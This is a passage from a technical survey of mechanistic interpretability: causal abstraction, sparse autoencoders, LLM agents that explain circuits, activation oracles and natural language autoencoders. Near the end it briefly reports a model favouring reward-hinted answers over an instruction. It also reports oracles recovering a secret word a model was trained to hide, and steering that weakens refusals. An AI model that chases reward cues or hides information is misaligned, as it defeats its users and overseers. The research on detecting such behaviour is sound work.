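| Zhu and colleagues | Shifts | A linear system; linear summaries that don't share variables | The most variation captured |
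| Saulus and colleagues | Setting individual variables | A known number of factors; anchors for each | The pattern of connections |

The method of Saulus and colleagues is the only one of the last three that lets a neuron belong to several high-level variables. This suits neural networks, where concepts often share neurons. However, it needs the anchors, and it is hard to check from the outside whether a network has them.

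### When a learned group of coordinates keeps its meaning

Sometimes the evidence can identify a group of coordinates but not the individual coordinates in it. Earlier work had shown that one can recover hidden variables by comparing observations before and after unknown interventions, provided that some interventions change each variable individually. *On the Identifiability of Causal Abstractions* drops this condition and calculates how detailed a causal model one can recover when interventions may change several variables at once. If two variables only ever change together, for example, one may have to treat them as a single block.

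Two networks trained to represent the same data could then learn the same blocks but use different coordinates within them. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, ask whether an intervention on a block keeps its meaning when the coordinates change this way. They assume that each high-level variable depends on exactly one block and that interventions set whole blocks.

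They prove that every causal abstraction built on the blocks survives if one reversibly re-expresses the coordinates inside each block and then moves coordinates to new positions. One must only keep track of which coordinates belong to which block. Any other reversible change breaks at least one such abstraction.

A two-bit example shows what can go wrong. The bits *X*₁ and *X*₂ are separate blocks, each carrying its own high-level variable. The same states can also be described by *Y*₁, which is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they are equal, and *Y*₂ = *X*₂.

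1. To set *X*₁ to 0, one has to make *Y*₁ equal to *Y*₂, because the bits differ exactly when *X*₂ is 1.
2. This is no longer an intervention that sets a variable to a constant. It copies whatever value *Y*₂ happens to have.
3. Recovering the first high-level variable now takes both *Y*₁ and *Y*₂, and so the two high-level variables no longer have separate locations.

No information is lost, and the two descriptions still make matching predictions if one also translates the interventions. But a researcher who set *Y*₁ to 0, believing it to be the first variable, would change a relation between two variables. The theorem covers only changes that are safe for every abstraction, so a change that mixes blocks may still be harmless in a particular case. For example, if a high-level variable depends only on whether two bits in a block differ, flipping both bits does not affect it, even if a bit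 from another block determines when they are flipped.

In a small artificial experiment, Zaghw and colleagues trained autoencoders independently, fitted a translation between their blocks, and transferred interventions from one autoencoder to another. The transferred interventions had approximately the intended effects. The practical advice is to intervene on whole blocks, since their internal coordinates may differ between training runs. This advice is useful only if researchers know each block's boundaries and the concept it represents.

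### Sparse autoencoders as a source of variables

The most common unsupervised way to obtain candidate variables from a language model is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE). If φ is the encoder that turns an activation *a* into features and ψ is the decoder that rebuilds it, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\lVert a-\psi(\varphi(a))\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert\varphi(a)\rVert_1\big]$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstructed activation, and the second penalises the total size of the features. Neither term measures the model's output or the effect of an intervention.

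Sparsity can select the wrong units. Suppose each activation is the sum of a direction for colour (red or blue) and a direction for shape (square or circle). The four directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. If a dictionary has one feature for each of the four properties, a red square activates two features, each at a strength of 1, and the penalty is 2. If it instead has one feature for each of the four combinations, a red square activates one feature at a strength of √2, and the penalty is about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, so training favours the second for its lower penalty, even though the first matches the two variables that generated the data.

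An SAE can also split one concept across several features. Under Zaghw and colleagues' theorem, a researcher would have to treat those features as a block, and clamping only one might not correspond to any intervention on the concept.

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) looks for larger units by dividing the whole activation space into subspaces with several dimensions each, chosen so that activations have close neighbours within each subspace. A subspace that holds a single variable with a few values should have this property, because many inputs share each value. The subspaces it found were mostly interpretable and depended less on one another, though the paper describes the division as not yet fine enough.

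Both methods produce candidate units. A list of features or subspaces doesn't specify how to compute one from another, so it can't be used to predict the effect of changing one. For the digit network, an SAE might supply a feature that is active when *x* + *y* is 9. Further experiments would be needed to show that the network adds *z* to that value, and that *H*₃ carries the same information without affecting the output. The units may still be useful as suggestions, even though SAE features did no better than plain neurons in the MIB benchmark when researchers had already named the variable.

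### The evidence needed to fix the variables

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, describe the missing property as identifiability, meaning that the evidence determines a single answer, apart from harmless relabelling. An autoencoder trained only to reconstruct its input lacks this property entirely, because any reversible mixing of its features gives exactly the same error if the decoder undoes it. One solution might have separate features for speech and music, while another with the same error blends them. Sparsity rules out many of these mixtures, but low error and few active features still don't show that the remaining solution is the only one.

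More informative data can help. Joshi and colleagues point to sparse shift autoencoders, which train on pairs of examples that differ in some unknown set of concepts. Suppose one coordinate represents colour and another represents shape, each with values of −1 and 1. A pair that differs only in shape then differs in one coordinate, but if we rotate the axes by 45°, it differs in both. A method that minimises the number of coordinates that change will therefore select the original axes over the rotated ones.

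Now suppose that colour and shape always change together, from (−1, −1) to (1, 1). This changes both coordinates on the original axes but only one on the rotated axes, so the method will select the rotated axes and return a single variable that blends colour and shape. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about text in which sentiment and topic always vary together. Better training cannot separate two concepts if they always vary together in the data.

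Given sufficiently varied pairs, sparse shift autoencoders are guaranteed to recover the concepts that vary, though not their order or scale. Researchers have to find or create those pairs and judge whether the variation in them covers the concepts of interest. They can check this requirement before training, which is harder to do for hidden anchors or the true number of factors.

Some uses require the evidence to identify the variables more precisely than others. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a block may be enough for steering a model's behaviour, since one can shift the whole subspace at once. Editing a particular piece of knowledge requires identifying the individual elements within the block.

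## Hypotheses proposed by language models

A language model can propose a high-level variable in ordinary words, without choosing it from a fixed list of circuits or formulas. Hayes and colleagues had a language model write programs for attention heads from recorded weights. Other systems also let the language model test and revise its hypotheses by running experiments on the network.

### Observing, proposing and testing

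Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) built HYVE, a system of this kind, in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* HYVE receives an already located circuit and a few examples of the network's inputs and outputs, then explains the circuit one component at a time.

In HYVE's running example, a small transformer reads a sequence of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For "c, x, a" it outputs 0, ½ and ⅓. The circuit consists of a feed-forward block in the first layer and an attention head in the second. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the language model, HYVE explained the feed-forward block as follows:

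1. Observe. It wrote code to record the block's output for different letters. The output for "x" was about 2.65 away from the outputs for other letters, which were within 0.07 of one another.
2. Propose. It suggested that the block signals whether the current letter is "x".
3. Intervene. It replaced the block's output for an "x" with its output for another letter, and the reverse. The network's answer moved 97% of the way to the other letter's answer in one direction and 99% in the other.
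4. Decide. It judged that the result supported the hypothesis and went on to the next component. After a failed test, it would have had to propose something else, with a limit of three hypotheses per component.

Finally, HYVE gives each component one of five role tags, such as "indicator", describes its role in a sentence, and infers the whole circuit's task.

The third step is an interchange intervention whose predicted result comes from a sentence rather than a causal model that can be run. This works when the sentence is precise. It worked less well for the attention head, which HYVE described as attending mainly to earlier "x"s and computing their running share. One test HYVE planned was to replace the head's output with its average and see how the answers changed. That would show whether the head matters, but not which letters it attends to. The judges marked the description only partly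 correct because, in the reference answer, the head attends equally to all earlier letters.

### Training a network to have a known answer

Scoring such explanations requires networks whose workings people already know. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* introduced a way to make them, called interchange intervention training. Distributed alignment search (DAS) leaves the network alone and learns where a variable is. Interchange intervention training does the reverse. A researcher chooses the high-level model and a location for each variable, then trains the network until swaps at those locations have the predicted effects. With θ for the network's weights and the earlier notation for everything else, training minimises

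$$\sum_{(b,s)}\mathrm{Loss}\big(N^{\theta}_{L\leftarrow s}(b),\;C_{S\leftarrow s}(b)\big)$$

For example, consider a network that computes "and" for two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its hidden neurons are

$$h_1=0.45x_1+0.05x_2,\qquad h_2=0.05x_1+0.5x_2$$

and it answers "true" if they add up to more than 1. It is right on all four inputs. The high-level model says that *h*₁ carries the first input and *h*₂ the second.

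With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, copying *h*₁ from the source should make both inputs count as 1, so the output should be "true". But the sum is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, and the network outputs "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail, giving an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 81.25%. One training step on this pair raises the two large weights by about 0.05, slightly strengthens the connections to the output, and lowers the threshold to about 0.95. The same swap then gives 1.08, and all 32 swaps pass.

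If the loss reaches zero on every pair, the high-level model is an exact abstraction. But the loss doesn't have to reach zero, since in this example it is still positive when the IIA reaches 100%.

Khan and colleagues' benchmark builds on InterpBench, an earlier collection of transformers based on short programs for tasks such as counting and sorting. InterpBench compiled each program into a transformer, then trained a second transformer to match the first when activations were swapped between inputs, penalizing any influence from components outside the circuit. Khan and colleagues took 84 of the trained circuits, with 163 components in total, and traced each component to the program step it carries out.

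Interchange intervention training provides a reliable answer about what each component passes on, but it doesn't control how the component computes it. An attention head could have the right effects without attending in the way the original program does, so one would want to check the trained head before marking a description of its attention wrong.

### How much of the score comes from experiments

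Khan and colleagues tested HYVE with four language models. Newer models now outperform all four, so the results don't show what such a system can achieve today.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role tags | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of role descriptions | 46% | 58% | 59% | 25% |
| Correct task descriptions | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
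| Correct task descriptions without the testing step | 60% | 65% | 69% | 24% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The role tags in this benchmark are easier to guess than they look, because attention heads can only be "aggregators" or "routers" and feed-forward blocks can only have the other three tags. Always guessing the most common tag for each type of component would be right 64% of the time. The sentences describing each role are more informative, and they scored at most 59%, with half credit for partly correct ones.

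HYVE can describe a task correctly without understanding the circuit, because it is given examples of the task and told to trust them over its findings about the components if the two conflict. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HYVE's fixed sequence of steps. It described the task correctly as often as HYVE did (77%), even though it intervened on the network in only 15 cases and never loaded the network in four.

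Khan and colleagues conclude that testing hypotheses is harder for these systems than proposing them. On a sample of 17 components, the three stronger models averaged 1.94 out of 2 for proposing hypotheses that followed from their observations. They scored between 1.24 and 1.71 for planning experiments that would test those hypotheses. GPT-5.4 planned the best experiments, but nearly half of its code failed, often because of ordinary programming mistakes.

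I would accept the second half of that conclusion more readily than the first.

A hypothesis can follow from an observation and still be wrong, and the ratings didn't measure how often the first hypothesis was right. The ratings of the experiments are also uncertain, because the two human raters agreed only moderately. But the coding failures are documented, and better tools could prevent many of them.

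### An addition circuit in Llama-3-8B

The benchmark networks are small and tidy, so Khan and colleagues also tried HYVE on ten components of Llama-3-8B that earlier work had linked to adding three numbers. They worked out reference roles by hand with their own interventions, and deliberately included components that look important but have little effect. Three people rated the descriptions.

| | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
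|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

The loop worked well when Claude studied one attention head. The head attended to the third number, so Claude proposed that it carries that number to the end of the prompt and that removing it would hurt accuracy. Removing the head changed nothing. Claude then proposed that the head is a backup, which matters only when two other heads are missing. Removing all three lowered accuracy much more than removing the other two alone, as the new hypothesis predicted. Stopping after a single failed swap would have missed the head's backup role, as in the earlier network with two copies of *x* + *y*.

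Gemini wrote the best task descriptions on the benchmark but did worst here. It often treated a component as a cause because the component's activity was correlated with the answer. Ten components are too few to rank the models, but the reversal suggests that good scores on the small networks don't guarantee similar results elsewhere.

### Comparing an agent with published explanations

For networks that nobody designed, the obvious way to check an agent's conclusions is to compare them with those of human experts. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tried this with six published circuits. Their agent, which used Claude Opus 4.1, chose its own experiments, made about 14 tool calls per component, and then grouped components with similar roles. GPT-5 matched each of the agent's explanations to a published one.

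The agent did fairly well, but so did a much simpler baseline in which Claude received a fixed set of experimental results and explained each component in one go. Designing its own experiments gave the agent no consistent advantage in agreeing with the experts.

One possible reason is that Claude already knew some of the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small, it listed specific heads and their published roles without any experiments. During the analysis, it never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations avoided the published terms, so its prior knowledge would have been easy to miss. For another circuit, it could guess a similar algorithm from the task alone.

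To see whether the experiments mattered at all, they mixed each result with a shuffled version of itself:

$$(1-\alpha)\times\text{original}+\alpha\times\text{shuffled}$$

The noise substantially reduced accuracy on the name-completion task once α exceeded 0.7, so Claude was not relying only on memory, which the noise would not have affected. Below 0.7, accuracy changed little, which could mean either that Claude was using its memory or that it could still detect the pattern despite the noise.

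The published explanations weren't always reliable either. One paper labelled an attention head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head". On 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time, yet an agent that questioned the label would have lost marks.

### Scoring explanations by swapping components

Haklay and colleagues propose a score that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the network's output. They exchange the weights that determine where a head attends (KQ) separately from those that determine what it copies (OV), and define the distance between two heads as

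$$d(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{KQ}}+\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the predicted probabilities change. A good grouping puts heads close to others in their own group and far from the rest. If *a* is a head's average distance to its own group and *b* its average distance to the nearest other group, its score is (*b* − *a*)/max(*a*, *b*). With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.3, for example, the score is 0.67.

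Across five circuits, random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, and the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's averages were between −0.13 and 0.07, about the same as the one-shot baseline's. In four of the five circuits, higher-scoring groupings tended to agree better with the experts'.

This is a sensible way to choose between several runs of an agent, but it tests only the grouping of heads, so an agent could group them perfectly and still describe every group wrongly. Two heads with almost no influence would also look interchangeable, even if they did different things.

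### Finding and describing features

Other agents work with individual features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of circuits. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) introduces InterpAgent, which has one part that finds features and another that explains them. The first part compares groups of prompts, such as Spanish and non-Spanish text, and picks out features that are more active in one group. The second writes a description of a feature, generates 12 prompts that should activate it and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, and revises the description based on how the feature responds.

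One feature was initially described as responding to expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting. The revised description was that it responded to informal French in those contexts. When several descriptions do equally well, InterpAgent reports that the feature may have more than one meaning.

The overall results provide little evidence that revision usually helps, though it clearly did in the French example. A revised description ranked above the original for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each original was compared with four revisions, so a revised description would come first 80% of the time if all five were equally good.

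The ranking uses seven measures, including how well a language model can use the description to pick out activating texts. None of the measures involves an intervention, though InterpAgent includes interventions as an optional extra. In one demonstration, pushing the network away from a feature direction related to explosives weakened its refusal of a hazardous request but not its refusal of an unrelated one.

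*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark, shows why the optional step matters. Agents receive a concept, such as Portuguese text, and search 131,072 features in Gemma-2-9B for the best match. The agents included Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, all newer than the models in the studies above. Their best score for picking out texts with the concept was 92.9, close to the 98.9 for features chosen by experts. Their best score for making the network produce the concept by turning up the feature was 31.5, compared with 57.8 for the experts' features.

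So an agent can find a feature that detects a concept without finding one that controls it, much as a probe can succeed where a swap fails. The comparison may account for part of the gap, since some of the expert features came from public steering presets. Tan and colleagues also found that agents often misread their own measurements.

### Models trained to predict interventions

Researchers can also train a language model to answer questions about a network directly, without giving it tools. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict the results of interventions. For example, the network reads "Paris is the capital of", and the researchers replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The trained model has to predict whether the network's answer will change and, if so, to what.

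Qwen3-8B, trained to explain its own interventions, got both parts right 64% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain Qwen, scored 54%, and Qwen without this training scored 5%. The researchers take the gap between the two trained models as evidence that a model has some advantage in explaining itself. But a baseline that always predicted no change and gave the usual answer correctly could score around 50%, because the researchers balanced the data so that about half the swaps changed the answer.

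These predictions are easy to check by running the intervention. But a language model can predict separate results without proposing a variable that explains them.

Activation oracles answer a wider range of questions. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes the oracle as a language model that receives another model's activations in place of some of its input tokens, followed by a question in plain language. In one test, the oracle has to recover a secret word that a model has learned to hide. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that oracles still make things up and give vague answers. It is also hard to tell whether an oracle has read the model's state or has reconstructed the input text and drawn its own conclusions. An oracle's failure to mention a concept doesn't prove that the concept is absent, since *When Activation Oracles Learn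 Not to Read* (2026) found blind spots for particular concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that giving oracles to interpretability agents has not clearly improved the agents' work.

### Describing an activation well enough to rebuild it

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed this requirement by training two language models together. One turns an activation *h* into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training minimises

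$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(\mathrm{AV}(h))\rVert^2$$

where AV is the model that writes the text and AR is the model that rebuilds the activation. For three Claude models, the rebuilt activations captured 60–80% of the variation in the originals.

These descriptions have suggested hypotheses that people then confirmed. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a prompt in English. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply, and before any plausible clue in the prompt, as if the model had inferred that Russian was the user's real language. This led the researchers to suspect a fault in the training data, where they found prompts translated into English paired with responses still in the original language. This is a good example of discovery because the training data provided evidence independent of the descriptions.

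The researchers also tested descriptions by intervention. Claude had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit". They changed the rabbit-related words to their mouse equivalents, rebuilt an activation from each version of the text, and took the difference, Δ. They then added it to the original activation with strength α:

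$$h\;\rightarrow\;h+\alpha\lVert h\rVert\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

The couplet now ended with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another experiment, the prompt asked for an odd number but hinted that even numbers earned a reward, and Claude usually gave an even one. After the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, Claude gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of the same kind. This result is stronger because the edit didn't mention odd numbers.

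### A description can work and still be false

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a sentence can identify an activation well enough to rebuild it and still be wrong about what the activation does. They also caution that, in the steering experiments, changing "reward" to "penalty" may act on the model like a new instruction. The experiments would then show that the added direction affects the choice, but not that the original activation was a belief about rewards.

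Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that language models' descriptions of activations made false claims about the input at a substantial rate. This rate stayed roughly flat even as the activations rebuilt from the descriptions improved. Deleting true claims from a description damaged the rebuilt activation more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

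*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested the objection. A true account of a conversation beat accounts of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But it beat fluent accounts of the same conversation, with one, two or four claims changed to be false, only 56–64% of the time, where chance is 50%.

A useful control for the steering experiments would be to edit a claim known to be false. If this steers the model as well as editing a true claim does, successful steering doesn't verify the description. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) have since reduced the number of false claims and used activations from several layers and positions. They also found that every measure improves at first, but long training can make the descriptions worse for some kinds of auditing.

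Even a true description of an activation supplies only a candidate variable, as an SAE feature does.

### What people still decide

| System | What people supply | What the language model supplies | Role of interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HYVE (Khan and colleagues) | Circuit, examples, helper code, prompts, role tags, judges | A role for each component; the task | A test of every hypothesis |
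| Agent of Haklay and colleagues | Task, circuit, starting prompts, tools, judge | Experiments, roles and groups | One of the available tools |
| InterpAgent (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando) | Features, labelled groups of prompts, seven measures | Test prompts and descriptions | Optional |
| Agents tested by Tan and colleagues | Concept, layer, features, scoring | Test texts and a choice of feature | Part of the final score |
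| Self-explaining models (Li, Guo and colleagues) | Types of question and the correct answers for training | Predicted results | The source of the correct answers |
| Natural language autoencoders (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues) | Layer, training texts, writing style | A description of each activation | A check that researchers run afterwards |

HYVE reduces one of these influences by hiding the role tags until it has tested its hypotheses. *Mechanist* (2026) automates more of the process with a system based on Claude Opus 4.7 that generates hypotheses, designs experiments and checks the results. People still provide the research request and a library of 32 methods, and the system draws its hypotheses from organised collections of earlier findings, including some from other disciplines.

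### Concepts without a human name

A model trained on human text is biased towards concepts that people already use. Researchers deliberately strengthen this bias when they train natural language autoencoders. The main training objective doesn't require readable English, so they first train the autoencoders on summaries written by Claude and then penalise them for drifting too far from that style. The 20–40% of variation that the descriptions miss might include concepts that are hard to put into words, but it might equally be noise or detail that a better description would capture.

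A language model can describe an unfamiliar variable by combining familiar concepts, as in "informal French about troubleshooting." It can also define an unnamed variable precisely with a formula, such as the remainder when 3*x* + 5*y* is divided by 7. It is less clear whether a model would propose such a variable when a network uses it.

We can't answer this question with current evaluations. HYVE's benchmark comes from programs that people wrote for recognisable tasks. In Haklay and colleagues' comparison, the judge had to match every explanation to a published one, so it would have counted a correct but new explanation as an error or as a version of a known one.

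For a better test, researchers could use interchange intervention training to make networks use randomly generated variables, like the remainder above, and see whether an agent recovers them without being told what kind of rule to look for. In a network not trained this way, the agent would have to write a rule that gives its new variable a value on every input. Researchers would then fix that rule and compare the variable's IIA on new inputs with that of the best variables people could suggest, using the same limits on the alignment. If the agent's variable scored clearly and repeatably higher, that would be good evidence that the agent had found something people had missed.

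## Whether defining the search space only moves the modeller's choices

An agent that writes its own hypotheses needs less from people than an ordinary swap test does, but people still choose its tools, its examples and the way to score its answers. Every method from distributed alignment search (DAS) onwards is similar in this respect, because it takes over one human decision and relies on several others. A sceptic could conclude that these methods only move the modeller's choices to an earlier stage:

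1. Every search needs a candidate space and a score for comparing the candidates.
2. The space and the score limit, or even fix, what the search can return.
3. A person chose the space and the score.
4. So the search only selects among answers that a person had already allowed, and it doesn't discover anything.

The premises are largely true, but they don't support a conclusion this strong.

### No learner can do without a preference

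Every search needs a space and a score, including searches that seem to have neither. For a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the space is the set of dictionaries of a given size, and the score is the training loss. A language model can propose any sentence, but its training makes some far more probable than others.

In machine learning, a bias is anything other than the examples themselves that leads a learner to prefer one generalisation to another. Tom Mitchell gave this definition in 1980, and Gordon and desJardins quote it in their review of work on bias. Mitchell argued that a learner with no bias could never go beyond the examples it had seen.

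For example, there are 16 possible rules that turn two bits into one. Suppose a learner has seen that (0, 0) gives 0, and that (0, 1) and (1, 0) both give 1. The two rules that fit are "or", which gives 1 for (1, 1), and "exclusive or" (xor), which gives 0. A learner that considers only rules of the form "at least *k* of the bits are 1" will choose "or", while one that considers only rules about whether some set of bits contains an odd number of 1s will choose xor. A learner with no preference between the two rules can't predict the output for (1, 1).

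Somebody who proposes a causal model by hand relies on a bias, just as automated search does, and usually hasn't written it down.

### Containing an answer and knowing it

If the learner also sees that (1, 1) gives 0, only xor fits, even with all 16 rules allowed. Listing the rules limited the possible answers, but the learner needed the observations to tell which one was right. Similarly, the whole numbers below 8,051 include both of its prime factors, but someone who specifies that range still has to search it to find 83 and 97.

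We can measure in bits how much the evidence and the learner's bias each contribute. Singling out one of 16 equally likely rules takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits, or four yes-or-no answers. Three observations supply three of these bits, leaving the learner's bias to supply the fourth, while four observations supply them all. By contrast, a researcher who proposes one model supplies the entire rule and learns only whether it passes the test.

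This count can make a method look better than it is, though. A circuit search in GPT-2 small has an enormous space, but it can't return a variable such as *x* + *y*, however many bits the evidence supplies.

A person doesn't have to define the whole space in advance, either. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, noted that a learner with a fixed language can't learn a concept which that language can't express, and they suggested a framework for extending the language automatically. Gordon and desJardins describe such a change of bias as a higher-level search. That search needs a space of possible languages, which a person presumably chose, so the sceptic can repeat the argument. But choosing a way to generate languages commits that person to much less than choosing a language, just as choosing a language commits them to less than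 choosing a model.

The timing of a choice also matters, because a candidate space adjusted until it gives a pleasing answer deserves more suspicion than one fixed before the search. The study of Llama's arithmetic used its results to renumber the days of the week, and then needed other evidence to test that choice.

The sceptic's conclusion is therefore true only in a sense that applies to every discovery. The more serious worry is that the choice of variables can favour some rules even when the space includes every possible rule. Searches usually favour short rules, and a rule's length depends on the variables available for writing it.

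### One network in two vocabularies

Suppose a network takes two bits, *A* and *B*, and outputs *A* xor *B*. Let *C* be a bit that is 1 when *A* and *B* differ. As in the earlier example of two bits in separate blocks, replacing *B* with *C* loses no information, because *B* = *A* xor *C*. We can therefore describe the network using either *A* and *B* or *A* and *C*.

A search for the shortest model will return *Y* = *A* xor *B* if its variables are *A* and *B*, and *Y* = *C* if they are *A* and *C*. The output depends on both variables in the first model, but *A* is irrelevant in the second.

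The two models differ even on what causes the output. When *A* and *B* are both 0, *C* and the output are 0 too. The difference appears if we then set *A* to 1 without changing the other variable.

| Vocabulary | What stays the same | State after setting *A* to 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* and *B* | *B* = 0 | *A* = 1, *B* = 0, *C* = 1 | 1 |
| *A* and *C* | *C* = 0 | *A* = 1, *B* = 1, *C* = 0 | 0 |

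*A* affects the output in one vocabulary but not in the other. Neither result is a mistake, because "change only *A*" is incomplete until we know which other variable has to stay the same.

Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, used this recoding to show that when a model includes *C* alone, "the effect of setting *C*" may have no single value. Starting from (0, 0), an experimenter can set *C* to 1 by changing either *A* or *B*. If a second output of the network copies *A*, it will be 1 if the experimenter changes *A* and 0 if they change *B*. The effect of setting total cholesterol is ambiguous in the same way. Spirtes adds that a randomised experiment would not reveal the ambiguity to the people running it.

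### Why the shortest description depends on the language

One might hope that sensible languages would agree about which model is shortest, and a well-known theorem seems to promise something of the kind. Write *K*ᵤ(*x*) for the length of the shortest program that produces *x* in language *U*. If *U* and *V* can both express any computation, then for every *x*

$$|K_U(x)-K_V(x)|\le c$$

where *c* depends on the two languages but not on *x*. The reason is that one can run any program written in *V* by putting an interpreter for *V*, written in *U*, in front of it. Changing languages therefore never costs more than the length of an interpreter.

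This invariance theorem is useful when *x* is long. If the shortest description of a file takes ten million bits, a 10,000-bit interpreter hardly matters. But a high-level model with three variables might take only 50 bits, and with the same interpreter the theorem allows its description lengths in the two languages to differ by 200 times that.

A small example shows how the ranking can change. Count each variable, operation and equals sign as one symbol, and require a model to define any bit that its language lacks, which costs five symbols. (These languages can't express every computation, but the arithmetic works the same way.)

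| Model | Length in the language with *A* and *B* | Length in the language with *A* and *C* |
|---|---|---|
| *Y* = *A* xor *B* | 5 | 10 |
| *Y* = *C* | 8 | 3 |

Switching languages changes each model's length by five symbols, so *c* is 5. One model's length can grow by *c* while the other's shrinks by *c*, so we need a gap of more than 2*c*, or ten symbols, to be sure that the same model wins in both languages. The gaps here are three and seven, and the winner changes.

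More data wouldn't help choose between the two models, because they predict the same output for every input. A common score adds the length of the model's description to the length of the data's description given the model's predictions, so each new observation adds the same amount to both models' totals.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, raise a related objection to a proposal that identifies agents by how well an objective compresses their behaviour. If the agent makes a single yes-or-no choice, its behaviour already has a very short description, so no objective can shorten it much.

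Length is more informative when a network uses the same quantity repeatedly. Suppose several outputs combine *C* with other bits, as in "*C* and *D*". In the language with *A* and *B*, defining *C* adds five symbols but removes two every time *C* replaces *A* xor *B*. With three or more uses, the definition makes the model shorter, and the shortest model in either language contains *C*.

### What inside the network could favour one vocabulary

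Whether later computations reuse *C* is a fact about the network, and other facts could also favour one vocabulary.

Whether a variable has a location of its own can depend on the layer. Suppose *C* depends only on whether the binary variables *A* and *B* are equal. In a layer with one neuron for *A* and another for *B*, no direction carries *C*. A weighted sum *aA* + *bB* that carried *C* would have to be the same for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so *a* + *b* = 0, and the same for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so *a* = *b*, which makes both weights zero. In a layer with one neuron for *A* and another for *C*, a researcher can swap *C* by itself, but no direction carries *B*. A network could easily contain both layers, one after the other. *A* and *B* would then be the right variables for one layer and *A* and *C* for the other, and it would be a mistake to ask which pair is correct for the whole network.

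Parts that fail separately also provide evidence. If damage to one neuron fixes *C* at 0 and leaves *A* alone, someone who describes the layer with *A* and *C* can say that one variable broke, while someone who uses *A* and *B* has to say that *B* now copies *A*, which is a strange way to describe a single broken part.

The distribution of inputs can also give evidence about which variables to use. Suppose *A* and *B* are each 1 in 10% of inputs, independently of each other. Then *C* is 1 in 90% of the inputs where *A* is 1, but in only 10% of those where *A* is 0, so *A* and *C* are not independent. *Variable Definition and Independent Components* (2022) applies a related idea, using independent components in the data to detect badly defined variables. However, if *A* and *B* are each 1 half the time, *A* and *C* are independent as well, and this evidence disappears. It is also only evidence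 about the inputs, and a network could process them using other variables.

To use any of these facts, a researcher needs a general rule, such as a preference for variables that have their own direction or that vary independently. The network doesn't supply that rule, but the researcher still has to look inside a particular network to learn whether the rule selects *B* or *C*. I think this is the best answer to the sceptic, though it's incomplete because the rules can conflict. If a layer has neurons for *A* and *C* and the inputs are the unequal ones above, a rule based on location selects *C* and one based on independence selects *B*, so a person has to decide which rule matters more.

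### Grue emeralds and mixed particles

Philosophers know this problem from Nelson Goodman's riddle about emeralds. *Counterfactuals and Grue* explains that something is grue if it is green and observed, or blue and unobserved. All observed emeralds are both green and grue, yet we take them as evidence that all emeralds are green, not that all emeralds are grue.

If we ignore colours other than green and blue, grue is another xor, since a thing is grue when exactly one of "green" and "unobserved" is true of it. The definition of grue mentions observation, but that isn't a good reason to reject it, because someone who grew up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would have to mention observation to define green.

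One popular reply relies on counterfactuals. If nobody had observed a certain green emerald, it would still have been green but would not have been grue. The reply works for emeralds because looking at a stone doesn't change its colour. It helps less inside a network, where an experimenter who changes *A* can hold either *B* or *C* fixed.

Spirtes showed how the problem affects causal models with an example about two particles. Their positions, *P*₁ and *P*₂, are independent, and each has a variance of 1. We can describe the same system with two mixtures:

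$$M_1=2P_1+P_2,\qquad M_2=P_1+2P_2$$

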